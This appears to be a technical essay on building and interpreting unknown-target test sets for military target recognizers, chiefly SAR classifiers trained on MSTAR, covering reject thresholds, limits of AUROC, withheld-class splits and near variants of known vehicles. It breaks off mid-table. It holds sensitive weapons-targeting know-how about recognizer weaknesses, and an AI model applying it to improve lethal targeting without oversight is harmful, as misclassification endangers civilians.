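# Constructing unknown-target test sets for military recognizers

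## What a test with unknown targets measures

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and classify objects of military interest in sensor data. The data may come from a video camera, a thermal imager or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes collected along a flight path. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the traditional two-stage design, in which a detector marks the spots in a scene that might hold a target and a classifier then classifies what is at each spot. "Recognizer" here means the classifier.

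Developers train a recognizer on images of a fixed list of vehicle classes, called its library. Many more vehicles exist than any library includes, and a vehicle outside the library is called an unknown. A recognizer that cannot reject an unknown will label it as the library vehicle it most resembles, so a fuel truck may appear on the operator's screen as a missile launcher. Some recognizers therefore have a reject option, which testers check by showing the recognizer unknowns and counting how many it rejects. That count depends on the threshold chosen for rejection and on which unknown vehicles the testers found.

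### One image through the recognizer

The recognizer computes how well each image matches every library class. It also computes a familiarity score, a single number for how much the image resembles anything in the training data. If the score is below a threshold that the developer or user has set in advance, the recognizer rejects the image. Otherwise, it outputs the name of the best-matching class.

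Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, use a neural network whose second-to-last layer turns each radar image into a vector of 128 numbers. The length of that vector is the familiarity score, averaged across networks when several are used together. If the score falls below a threshold, the output is −1, meaning no library class; otherwise it is a class name. Length tracks familiarity only because training penalizes target images whose vectors are shorter than a set margin (50 in their experiments) and non-target images whose vectors have any length above zero. The hope is that vehicles absent from training will also produce short vectors.

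A score can also be higher for unfamiliar objects. *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, Turnbaugh's 2009 doctoral dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), describes such a method by an earlier researcher, Friend. The method measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from a radar signature to the nearest class template, which scales the distance by how much that class varies. Friend set the threshold for each class at the largest distance among the training examples that the recognizer had identified correctly, and any signature beyond it was labeled "out-of-library".

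Turnbaugh's recognizer can also withhold a name when an image fits two library classes about equally well, which he calls a non-declaration. This differs from rejecting a vehicle as unknown, but the operator gets no name in either case, so a test report has to state whether its refusals include non-declarations.

### From error rates to encounters

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 images of library vehicles and 200 images of unknowns through a recognizer at one threshold. The recognizer rejects 50 of the library-vehicle images and 150 of the unknown images, meaning it does not name a class for them. Its false rejection rate, the share of library-vehicle images it rejects, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Its rejection rate, the share of unknown images it rejects, is 150 in 200, or 75%.

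In use, unknowns may be much rarer than they were in the test. Take 10,000 encounters, 200 of them with unknowns, and let both rates carry over unchanged:

| | Refused | Given a library name |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 known vehicles | 490 | 9,310 |
| 200 unknown vehicles | 150 | 50 |

In 10,000 encounters in use, the recognizer gives a target's name to 50 unknown vehicles and refuses to name 490 known ones. Only 150 of its 640 refusals, about 23%, are of real unknowns, compared with 150 of 200 in the test, even though the recognizer has not changed. An operator who learns that most refusals are of ordinary library vehicles may stop looking into them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 encounters were with unknown vehicles instead, 500 of those vehicles would get a library name, and about one in sixteen of the names given would be for a vehicle that is not in the library.

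Turnbaugh distinguishes the engineer's question of how often a vehicle of a given class gets the right label from the user's question of how often a given label is right. Rejection rate and false rejection rate both answer the engineer's question. Using them to answer the user's question requires an estimate of how common unknowns will be.

The recognizer may also misname some of the 9,310 vehicles it accepts, and published accuracy figures need careful reading. In the results for Friend's method that Turnbaugh reproduces, the accuracy on library vehicles leaves every refused image out of the denominator. One run with a single look at each vehicle had 95% accuracy on library vehicles and caught 70% of the unknowns, but the recognizer declared a class for only 23% of the images.

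The two errors harm different people. Labelling a civilian lorry as a launcher can lead to an attack on the lorry, while labelling a hostile launcher as unknown may let it survive to fire. Turnbaugh draws a similar distinction. He calls an error critical when the recognizer puts a hostile vehicle on the non-hostile side or the reverse, and non-critical when it gets the side right but the name wrong. But his formula covers only ten trained classes, so it doesn't account for unknown vehicles that are given a name, and he has to set a separate minimum for the share of unknowns caught.

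The rejection rate is an even coarser measure. It gives the same weight to an unknown lorry labelled as a tank and an unknown tank labelled as some other tank. It also counts an unknown launcher that the recognizer rejects as a success, although the operator still does not know that a launcher is there.

### What AUROC leaves out

Raising the threshold makes the recognizer reject more unknowns, but also more known vehicles. For a measure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They plot the rejection rate against the false rejection rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that the recognizer scores a randomly chosen unknown image as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

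A user has to work at one point on the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC) does not determine where that point lies. Suppose one recognizer scores 90% of unknown images below every known image and the other 10% above every known image. A second recognizer scores 90% of known images above every unknown image and the other 10% below every unknown image. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the user tolerates a false rejection rate of 5%, the first recognizer rejects 90% of the unknowns and the second rejects none.

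Real results also show a gap, though a less stark one, between the area under the curve and performance at a chosen threshold. Flynn and colleagues combined 25 networks, each trained on rendered images (computed from three-dimensional models) plus 250 measured ones (taken by a real radar), and reported an AUROC of 0.952. With refusals switched off and only target images in the test, the combination named 92% correctly. With a threshold in place and confusers counted as an extra class, overall accuracy was 74%. They attribute much of the loss to confusers that were given the names of two particular library classes. A different way of combining 25 networks gave an AUROC of 0.951 and an overall accuracy of 76%, so the two measures rank the methods differently. AUROC also does not measure whether the names are right. A single network trained on rendered images alone had an AUROC of 0.823 but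 named only 43% of the targets correctly.

Flynn and colleagues chose their threshold by a common rule: take the point where the rejection rate exceeds the false rejection rate by the widest margin. The rule looks neutral, but it sets a price. Write *p* for the share of unknowns among encounters, *R* for the rejection rate, *F* for the false rejection rate, *a* for the cost of naming an unknown and *b* for the cost of refusing a known vehicle. The expected cost per encounter is

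*p · a · (1 − R) + (1 − p) · b · F*

and picking the largest *R − F* amounts to minimizing this cost when *p · a = (1 − p) · b*. With unknowns at 2% of encounters, that means treating one named unknown as 49 times as bad as one refused library vehicle. With unknowns at 20%, the ratio is 4. A commander might want either ratio, or neither, and should not get one by default. A better habit is to report results across a range of thresholds, as *Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition* (2003) did for public radar data.

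### Mission targets and confusers

The margin rule also requires some images of unknowns before the test begins, because the person setting the threshold can't compute *R* without them. The training method of Flynn and colleagues needs non-target images too. If the same vehicles then appear in the test as unknowns, the recognizer has already been tuned or trained on them.

Flynn and colleagues divide their vehicle classes into mission targets, in-library confusers and out-of-library confusers. Mission targets are the classes the recognizer must name. In-library confusers appear in training without their class names, as examples of what to reject (a form of outlier exposure). Out-of-library confusers appear only in the test. In their experiment, ten classes were mission targets, three were in-library confusers and the rest were out-of-library confusers. Only the out-of-library group tests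 how the recognizer treats a vehicle it has never seen. A high refusal rate on in-library confusers shows that the network learned to reject the classes it was trained to reject.

"Confuser" is the older word in radar testing for a non-target object that resembles a target. In a study of how well missile launchers could be found in simulated SAR images, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1999) used the word for the zero to four M-548 vehicles they placed in the scenes. The word describes a vehicle's role in a test, not a property of the vehicle. Turnbaugh's list of targets describes the Smerch rocket launcher as a "Scud Confuser", even though the Smerch is one of his ten library classes.

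Systematic testing of this kind developed around MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research programme of the 1990s. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) set out a framework for designing, running and interpreting evaluations of SAR recognizers. The programme also produced a public set of measured SAR images of ground vehicles. Its ten-class version became a standard test bed, alongside a three-class benchmark. The Air Force Research Laboratory's list *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), compiled in October 2003, already had more than a hundred entries.

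The confuser tests on the MSTAR data were small. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, used two confusers from earlier studies and added two new ones. They also ran a test with eight target classes and two confusers, which they presented as the first of its kind. Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, used the three-class benchmark with two confusers. They scored false alarms on confusers separately from those on clutter, which is sensible because a recognizer that rejects background may still mistake a similar vehicle for a target. Patnaik and Casasent (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, applied the approach to the larger ten-class set.

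Researchers at AFIT called the same problem "out-of-library". Friend and Turnbaugh used a different collection, SAR data on 15 vehicles recorded at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and reduced it to one-dimensional profiles of echo strength against range. Ten vehicles formed the library. The five outside it were a BMP-1, a BTR-70 troop carrier, an SA-13 missile vehicle, an SA-8 missile launcher and the SA-8's reload vehicle.

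The results on those five vehicles vary widely. Friend's distance threshold caught between 59% and 72% of the out-of-library examples in one set of runs, but only 35% to 50% in another, where an optimizer had tuned the system under limits on its other errors. In one radar channel, going from one look at a vehicle to ten raised accuracy on library vehicles from 95% to 98% but cut the share of unknowns caught from 70% to 59%. Turnbaugh's own detector improved with more looks in the same channel, from 66% at one look to 95% at ten. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the detector, its settings and the number of looks, even when the unknowns are the same five vehicles.

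The newer public resource is SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which the Air Force Research Laboratory released to help researchers train on simulated data. It covers ten classes and pairs measured images from the MSTAR collection with images rendered from three-dimensional models of the same vehicles at the same viewing angles, so researchers can train on one kind of image and test on the other. Flynn and colleagues added more MSTAR vehicles to make SAMPLE+, which uses rendered images and at most 250 measured ones for training, and only measured images for testing.

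### There is no list of unknowns

A tester who wants to know how a recognizer handles a library vehicle can collect more images of it at other angles, in other weather or with its hatches open. The class has a name, and in principle the tester can find examples. Testers have no such list of classes for unknowns. Turnbaugh credits the point to Leap, another AFIT researcher, who observed that nobody can train a recognizer on out-of-library classes as such, because no examples of them exist.

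Leap created artificial unknowns to train a detector. He marked the regions of the measurement space where no library vehicle fell and trained the detector to treat points there as out-of-library. This worked on artificial data with bell-shaped clusters, but it did poorly on the Eglin radar data because the five real unknown vehicles fell in the same regions as the library vehicles.

Methods that avoid unknowns in training still tend to need them elsewhere. Turnbaugh calls a method "blind" if it sets its thresholds from library training data alone, and Friend's largest-distance rule seems to qualify. But Turnbaugh points out that finding the rule's best setting would require out-of-library test data. Anyone who supplies those data has to guess what the recognizer will encounter.

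The 75% in the worked example depends on the same guess. Test unknowns are images of the vehicles that a tester could get, often a handful of types, and in the AFIT work two of the five belonged to the same missile system. If the 200 unknown images were instead independent draws from everything unfamiliar that the recognizer will encounter, 150 refusals would fix the rejection rate to within about six percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. Another thousand images of the five AFIT vehicles would not reduce the uncertainty about a sixth.

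## Withholding known vehicle classes from training

Developers cannot collect images of vehicles they have never heard of, but they can leave a few labelled classes out of training and use the images of those classes as the unknowns in the test. This method requires no new vehicles, flights or computer models. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) describes it as the prevalent way of testing in open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that can reject what they were not trained on. However, the result can range from excellent to worse than chance depending on which classes the developer leaves out.

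### From an archive to a test set

The ten-class MSTAR set shows how it works. Its classes are the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers, the D7 bulldozer, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. A tester who wants three unknowns would do the following:

1. Pick three classes, say the T-62, the D7 and the ZIL-131, and remove every image of them from the training data.
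2. Train the recognizer on the other seven.
3. Set the rejection threshold without looking at the three withheld classes.
4. Run fresh images of all ten classes through the recognizer.
5. Compute the rejection rate on the three withheld classes and the false rejection rate on the seven library classes, then start again with a different three.

The images of library vehicles in step 4 must also be absent from the training set, because the recognizer would recognize its own training images too easily. The usual practice with MSTAR is to train on images taken at an elevation angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°.

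Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong, since many methods need some unknowns for tuning. Kirchheim and colleagues therefore divide the classes into as many as four groups: known classes, unknowns for training, unknowns for tuning, and unknowns for the final test. This is easy with a thousand classes of photographs. With only ten classes of vehicles, each class used for tuning leaves one fewer for the known group or the final test, and developers will be tempted to use one group for two purposes.

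*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR (2023)* partly works around the shortage by simulating unknown targets during training. Six MSTAR classes are known and four are unknown. In each round of training, the method randomly picks four of the six known classes to treat as known and treats the other two as unknown. The 15 possible pairs give the network some variety in what it is trained to reject, and the four test unknowns are kept out of training.

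In every variant, the procedure tests a method of building recognizers, not the recognizer that goes into service. A developer who has good images of the T-62 is very unlikely to field a system that cannot identify it, so after the test the developer adds the three withheld classes to the training set. The resulting ten-class recognizer has a different library and probably a different threshold, and nobody has measured how often it rejects unknown targets. An outside tester cannot repeat the test on the finished recognizer either, because it has been trained on every class in the archive.

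### Choosing the classes to leave out

Researchers often choose the withheld classes at random. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary and thermal images of a pickup, a sport vehicle and six types of military vehicle. Five of the eight types were drawn at random as the library of known classes, and the other three served as unknowns. A random draw stops the developer from picking unknowns that make the recognizer look good, but it ignores the recognizer's purpose. For example, it may put the pickup in the library, where a military user would probably not want it.

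Choosing the withheld classes by role, as Flynn and colleagues did with their mission targets and confusers, avoids that problem and makes the test more like the intended use. But the withheld classes may then be easy to reject. If the library consists of tanks and troop carriers and the unknowns are a bulldozer and a truck, a high rejection rate is weak evidence that the recognizer would reject an unfamiliar tank. A tester can correct for this by grading the withheld classes on how closely they resemble those in the library.

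For convenience, testers also tend to choose vehicles with few images as the unknowns, because a class with forty images is nearly useless for training but usable in a test. This removes little training data, but the rejection rate is then estimated from few images. The reasons a class has few images may also make it unusual. For example, the vehicle may have been borrowed, or all its images collected in a single day.

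Alphabetical order can determine which classes are withheld. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) numbered the ten MSTAR classes alphabetically. One of their test cases used the first five as the library and the last five as the unknowns, and another swapped the two halves. This order happens to put the BMP-2, the BRDM-2 and both BTRs in one half and both tanks in the other.

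### What openness counts

Papers often describe the difficulty of a split by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

Training classes are those the recognizer trains on, target classes are those it must name, and test classes are all those that appear in the test, known and unknown together. With seven known MSTAR classes and three withheld ones, the numbers are 7, 7 and 10, so openness is 1 − √(14/17), or about 9%. With three known and seven withheld it is 32%. If nothing is withheld it is zero. (A simpler formula, 1 − √(training classes / test classes), is also in use and gives 16% for the seven-three split, so openness figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

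Openness is calculated only from the numbers of classes. There are 120 ways to withhold three classes from ten, and all have an openness of 9%, whether the withheld vehicles closely resemble some in the library or look like none of them.

Lee and Kim's five splits, each using a quarter of the available training images, show how much this leaves out. One of the detectors they tested uses the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to each library class and sets its thresholds by the same largest-distance rule as Friend's.

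| Classes withheld | Openness | AUROC | Rejection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 18% | 0.91 | 79.6% | 14.7% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 18% | 0.45 | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 18% | 0.72 | 39.7% | 10.0% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 9% | 0.46 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 32% | 0.92 | 21.6% | 1.0% |

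Swapping which alphabetical half was withheld didn't change openness and barely changed the false rejection rate, but the rejection rate for unknown vehicles fell from about 80% to 9% when the withheld half was 2S1 to BTR-70. In that split, the recognizer rejected its own library vehicles more often than unknown ones. Openness would also have misranked the difficulty of two of the splits, because the one with the highest openness had the highest AUROC and the one with the lowest openness had one of the two worst.

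The 2S1 and the BMP-2 were both in the library in the two splits with an AUROC above 0.9, and both were withheld in the two splits below 0.5. Perhaps they are hard to reject, or perhaps training without them gives the network a poorer representation of known vehicles. Five splits can't establish the cause, because every change to the unknowns also changed the library, and the table has one value per split with no spread over repeated training.

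Difficulty also depends on the detector. Lee and Kim's own method uses the differences between a test image's features and those of the training images in each class. On the split that withheld the 2S1, BMP-2 and BTR-70, applying the Mahalanobis detector to these differences raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.87. On the 2S1-to-BTR-70 half, it raised AUROC only from 0.45 to 0.63. So no single number could measure a split's difficulty for every recognizer. Despite the large gain in AUROC on the three-class split, the rejection rate at the threshold rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%.

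### How many splits are enough

The standard remedy is to average over several random splits, usually three to five. Kirchheim and colleagues found no theoretical or empirical reason for that number and tested whether it is enough. Their argument applies to radar, but their numerical results don't, because they worked with photographs and images of digits.

They began with five splits of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network 100 times on each, changing only the random seed, which controls settings such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. AUROC differed between splits, as expected, but it also varied considerably within a single split, so one training run per split can't separate the effect of the split from that of the seed.

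Kirchheim and colleagues ran five rejection methods on four sets of colour images, with 1,000 random splits and trainings per method and set. To imitate an ordinary paper, they drew five of the 1,000 results for each method, averaged them and picked the method with the best average. They repeated this 10,000 times. If five splits were enough, the same method should have won nearly every time. But three of the five methods each had a substantial chance of winning, and for one data set and one measure all five won more than 15% of the time. Five or fewer runs were enough to show a statistically significant difference between two methods for only six pairings, and for some pairings 1,000 runs weren't enough.

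Most of the military results are fragile. Safaei and colleagues tested three random splits of the 56 possible with eight vehicle types, running each three times. On thermal images taken at 3,000 metres, their method had an average AUROC of 0.875 and the simplest alternative 0.861, with standard deviations of 0.086 and 0.071. On visible-light images from all ranges combined, the averages were 0.949 and 0.947. These two comparisons don't show that their method is better, though it may well be, and its lead is wider at 1,000 metres.

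The small size of military data sets is an advantage here. Nobody can run every split of a thousand classes, but running all 120 splits of ten radar classes takes a modest amount of computing, given that Kirchheim and colleagues did all their colour-image runs in about 113 hours on two graphics processors. A tester with ten classes can therefore publish the whole distribution of results, including the worst case, so the findings don't depend on which of those ten vehicles happened to be withheld.

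### 250 random runs on MSTAR

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) of the Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to build a recognizer that could learn a new vehicle from a handful of images. He first trained a network to extract features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them of ship-like targets and none of MSTAR vehicles. He then froze that network and trained a small classifier on top of it, using 1 to 25 images of each library class.

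In each of 250 runs, he drew seven of the ten MSTAR classes at random as the library and used the other three as unknowns. If the draws were independent, they would be expected to cover about 105 of the 120 possible splits. The familiarity score was the classifier's highest class probability after rescaling. He trained one version of the classifier on library images alone. For the other, he added outlier exposure, reusing the 100,000 mostly ship images as examples for which the classifier should assign equal probability to all seven classes.

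He tested both versions on the withheld classes and on five other kinds of unknown: simulated radar images of vehicles on three different backgrounds, handwritten digits, and random noise. With ten training images per class, the average AUROCs were:

| Unknowns in the test | Library images only | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three withheld MSTAR classes | 0.702 | 0.762 |
| Simulated vehicles, road background | 0.588 | 0.966 |
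| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 0.539 | 0.924 |
| Simulated vehicles, grass background | 0.442 | 0.881 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.166 | 0.963 |
| Random noise | 0.217 | 0.996 |

With outlier exposure, the withheld vehicles were by far the hardest unknowns, as one would expect, since a T-62 resembles a T-72 more than random noise does. Averaging the six rows would give an AUROC of about 0.92, even though the recognizer's AUROC on real unfamiliar vehicles is only 0.76.

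In the column without outlier exposure, the withheld vehicles were the easiest unknowns to detect, and the classifier was usually more confident about noise and handwritten digits than about actual library vehicles. Inkawhich called this surprising and left it for later work. Kirchheim and colleagues saw something similar with photographs. A plain classifier trained on part of an image collection tended to separate noise from the known classes less well than it separated withheld classes from them. They concluded that a withheld-class score is not a lower bound on performance. Whether withheld classes are the worst case, as testers might reasonably assume, depends on how the developer trained the recognizer.

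Outlier exposure also helped far less with the withheld vehicles than with the other unknowns, adding 0.06 to their AUROC, compared with roughly 0.4 for the simulated vehicles and nearly 0.8 for noise. More images of the library vehicles did help, because a recognizer has to learn the T-72 in some detail before it can distinguish a T-62 from it. With outlier exposure, AUROC on the withheld classes rose from 0.56 with one image per library class to 0.84 with 25, while the scores on the other unknowns changed much less.

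These 2023 figures come from a small classifier trained on very few images, so they don't show what a current recognizer with hundreds of images per class can do. Inkawhich reports only the mean AUROC over the 250 runs, so a reader can't tell whether most splits gave something near 0.76 or whether the results were as scattered as Lee and Kim's.

### Familiar vehicles from an unfamiliar angle

Inkawhich then asked whether his recognizer could accept library vehicles under new conditions and still reject unknown ones. He plotted the familiarity scores of three groups of images: library vehicles at 15°, close to the 17° of the training images; library vehicles at 30°; and withheld vehicles under the standard 15° conditions.

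The library vehicles at 15° had scores fairly well separated from those of the withheld vehicles, but the library vehicles at 30° had low scores much like the withheld ones. A threshold strict enough to reject most withheld vehicles would therefore also reject most library vehicles seen from 30°, while one loose enough to accept those library vehicles would let many withheld vehicles through. Inkawhich judges that this design cannot both accept library vehicles at 30° and reject withheld vehicles.

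In a separate test with four library classes and ten training images of each, the version with outlier exposure still classified 74% of the 30° images correctly. The score seems to respond to any difference from the training images, and a new viewing angle can affect it as much as a new vehicle.

An ordinary withheld-class test doesn't show how often a recognizer rejects library vehicles seen from new angles, because it takes the library and withheld images at the same angle so that only class is meant to differ. In use, the recognizer will see library vehicles from many angles, and its false rejection rate will be higher than the test reported. A user who finds too many false rejections will loosen the threshold, which will also lower the rejection rate on unknowns. The simplest fix is to test library vehicles at 30° as well as 15° and report a false rejection rate for each angle. MSTAR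 has 30° images for some of its classes.

### Rejection rates class by class

With a rejection rate for each withheld vehicle, readers could answer many of the questions that the averages leave open, but such rates are hard to find for military vehicles. Inkawhich and Safaei and colleagues give averages over splits, and Lee and Kim's rejection rates pool all the withheld classes in a split.

A pooled rejection rate can hide complete failure on one vehicle. In Lee and Kim's best five-class split, the recognizer rejected 79.6% of the 1,677 images of withheld vehicles, so it gave a library name to about 342. It could have given a library name to all 274 images of the ZIL-131 truck and still scored 79.6%. The same is true of the bulldozer, the T-62 and the anti-aircraft gun, which had 273 or 274 images each. Pooling also weights each vehicle by its number of images, so the T-72, with 582, counts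 for more than twice as much as the T-62.

When the withheld classes have very different numbers of images, a pooled rejection rate can still limit what the rate for a single class could be. In the swapped split, the recognizer rejected about 162 of 1,825 withheld images. Even if all 162 were BMP-2 images, it would have rejected only 28% of that class.

Ship researchers have gone further. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, withheld cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers in turn and trained on the remaining two classes each time. They did this on two satellite radar collections, with six pretrained networks and four familiarity scores. They report AUROC and not a rejection rate at a threshold, but they report it separately for each withheld class. For a score based on the distance to the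 nearest library class, the best of the six networks achieved:

| Withheld class | FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 m) | OpenSARShip (about 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Fishing | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | 0.88 | 0.48 |

A tester who had withheld only tankers would have called the method good on one collection and useless on the other. These values also overstate the performance a user could expect, because each cell shows the best network's result for that class, and a user would have to choose one network in advance.

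Accuracy on the library classes did not predict how well the networks rejected the unknown class. On FUSARShip, the networks detected the unknown best when tankers were withheld, although they were then worst at telling the two library classes apart. When cargo ships were withheld, they classified the library classes very well but detected the unknown poorly. Awais and colleagues suggest that detection depends on where the withheld class falls among the features of the known ones, which high accuracy on the library does not reveal. They recommend testing several withheld classes as standard practice. Their experiment, with only three classes and a library of two, is much smaller than a military one would be, but a military tester could easily copy the format of their results.

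### Every withheld class was already in the archive

Better splits and fuller reporting would make withheld-class tests more accurate for the vehicles in the archive, but they can't add new vehicles to it. Each of the ten MSTAR classes is there because somebody could obtain an example, collect radar images of it and label them. All 120 splits use those same ten classes. Developers can't withhold a vehicle that no one on their side has been able to obtain, and handling such vehicles is a large part of what a reject option is for.

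Withheld classes are also less unknown than they look, because the recognizer's designers have usually seen them. In more than two decades of work on MSTAR, researchers have kept the network designs, features and scores that did well on its ten classes. If someone now withholds the T-62, the recognizer trains on no images of it, but its method may have been chosen partly for its results on the T-62. Choosing the withheld classes at random does not fix this, because researchers have already used all ten classes to select methods.

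## Near variants of known vehicles

Testers who cannot get a new type of vehicle can often get a modified version of a known one, such as a T-72 tank with extra fuel drums, added armour or a different turret. Armies regularly modify their vehicles, so these near variants are probably among the most common unfamiliar objects in use. A recognizer should always reject a vehicle from a class withheld from its library, such as a bulldozer, but someone has to decide whether it should name a T-72 with new armour or reject it as unknown.

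### Name it or reject it

Bhanu and Jones, in *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models* (2001), built a recognizer from radar images of four MSTAR vehicles: one T-72, one BMP-2, one BTR-70 and one ZSU-23/4. They tested it on two other T-72s, two other BMP-2s and a BRDM-2, which was outside the library. At one threshold, the results were:

| Test vehicles | Named BMP-2 | Named T-72 | Named BTR-70 | Named ZSU-23/4 | Rejected |
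|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other BMP-2s | 179 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Two other T-72s | 4 | 143 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| BRDM-2 | 30 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 178 |

Bhanu and Jones counted the other T-72s as targets, so the 143 images that the recognizer named T-72 are successes and the 50 rejections are errors, which gives a false rejection rate of 25%. If the user instead wants to know when a tank is not the one in the library, the 50 rejections are successes and the other 147 images are errors, although the recognizer's output is the same.

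The choice also changes the rejection rate, which is 178 of 246 (72%) if the BRDM-2 is the only unknown and 260 of 661 (39%) if the other T-72s and BMP-2s count as unknowns too.

Even the BRDM-2 is not consistently classed as a target or a confuser. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a package of MSTAR test exercises that the Air Force Research Laboratory posted in 2003. In this package, the BRDM-2 and every version of the T-72 are targets. The confusers are a bulldozer, a truck, background clutter and a test object called SLICY.

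Near variants are difficult partly because a vehicle has several correct labels. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) separates three levels: the broad class (tank or truck), the type (T-72 or M1A1) and the individual vehicle (a particular serial number). A T-72 with reactive armour (explosive blocks fixed to the hull) belongs to the library at the first two levels, but it may be an unknown if the library lists versions, which fall between type and individual vehicle.

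A recognizer can't infer from a small library how specific its classes are meant to be. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate this with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that then meets a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if they are dogs and cats. With so few classes, many features separate them equally well, and the training images don't show which ones matter. A library of one T-72 and one BMP-2 has the same problem. Developers can supply the missing information by adding a second version of the T-72, either under the same label or under its own.

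The user should decide whether a variant counts as unknown, because the choice depends on what they will do with the recognizer's answer. If a commander would treat a T-72 the same with or without reactive armour, rejecting the armoured one gains nothing. Rejecting a recovery vehicle built on a tank hull could be useful, because it has no gun but may look much like the tank on radar.

### What MSTAR varied

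The MSTAR programme aimed to develop recognizers that could still identify a vehicle under changed conditions, which it called extended operating conditions. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) list variations in viewing angle, articulation (moving parts such as a turret), configuration (equipment fitted or removed), partial concealment and differences between vehicles of the same class. They favour recognizers that predict a vehicle's radar image from a model, because developers can adjust the model to a new condition. A recognizer that matches images against stored measurements covers only the conditions in its database.

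The public MSTAR images include eleven T-72s. In the inventory by Wise and colleagues, eight are version variants, five carry fuel drums, one has reactive armour, and one also appears with its turret and hatch moved. Four of the five tanks with fuel drums are also version variants, and the only tank with reactive armour is also a version variant with fuel drums. If a recognizer rejects that tank, a tester can't tell which of the three changes was responsible. The images with moved turrets were all taken at elevation angles of 30° or 45°, so a test at the usual 15° and 17° leaves out articulation.

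Ross and Mossing drew on three years of independent MSTAR evaluations for their framework, which treats the selection of test conditions as part of the evaluation method. Worrell, Parker and Bryant report that, for some vehicles, radar signatures varied enough within a class to make recognition difficult. Bhanu and Jones had found in earlier work that configuration differences caused more trouble than articulation. However, their articulation tests used the same physical vehicle as the library, while their configuration tests used a different one, which complicates the comparison.

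Some of what testers attribute to a modification may be ordinary variation between individual vehicles. Wise and colleagues list all three BMP-2s as nominal, with no version or configuration change, but Bhanu and Jones's recognizer, built from one of them, rejected 15% of the images of the other two.

Variants and confusers need to be tested at the same threshold. Bhanu and Jones's four-vehicle recognizer identified between 92% and 94% of the variant images correctly with rejection switched off, but only 78% at the threshold in the table above. Combining the higher figures from a variant test with the 72% rejection rate from a separate confuser test would be misleading, because the recognizer doesn't achieve both at the same threshold. Patnaik and Casasent's 2007 tests also included both variants and confusers, along with clutter. They kept confusers and clutter out of both training and validation,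 and concluded that their method carried over well from three classes to ten.

### Grading unknowns by their nearest known class

Near variants should be harder to reject than other unknowns, and researchers can measure how much harder if they grade the unknowns first. Vaze and colleagues did this for the bird, car and aircraft photographs in their Semantic Shift Benchmark, grading each unknown class by its similarity to the most similar class in the library. An unknown that closely resembles one library class is hard even if it differs greatly from all the others.

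For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species *i* has a list of numbers **m**ᵢ recording how often each attribute appears in its images. The similarity of two species is

*s*(*i*, *j*) = **m**ᵢ · **m**ⱼ / (|**m**ᵢ| |**m**ⱼ|)

which is 1 if the attributes occur in the same proportions and 0 if the species share none. An unknown species is graded by its highest similarity to any library species. Vaze and colleagues drew a million random libraries and kept the one with the hardest unknowns, so the bird results describe a deliberately difficult case.

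The aircraft test set used the naming hierarchy of manufacturer, family (such as the A330) and variant (such as the A330-200 or A330-300). The library had 50 variants. The hard unknowns were other variants of families already in the library, the civilian counterpart of a T-72 with different equipment.

An ordinary classifier that used its highest raw class output as the score had an AUROC of 0.907 on the easy aircraft and 0.823 on the medium and hard aircraft combined. The combined figure is an average weighted by the number of images, so the AUROC on the hard aircraft alone would range from about 0.71, if the medium aircraft were no harder than the easy ones, to 0.82, if the medium and hard aircraft were equally difficult.

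Vaze and colleagues also report average precision for each grade separately. This measures how pure the rejections are, averaged over thresholds. The value expected by chance equals the share of unknowns in the test, which differs between the grades:

| Grade | Nearest relation in the library | Unknown variants | Average precision | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | None from the same manufacturer | 20 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
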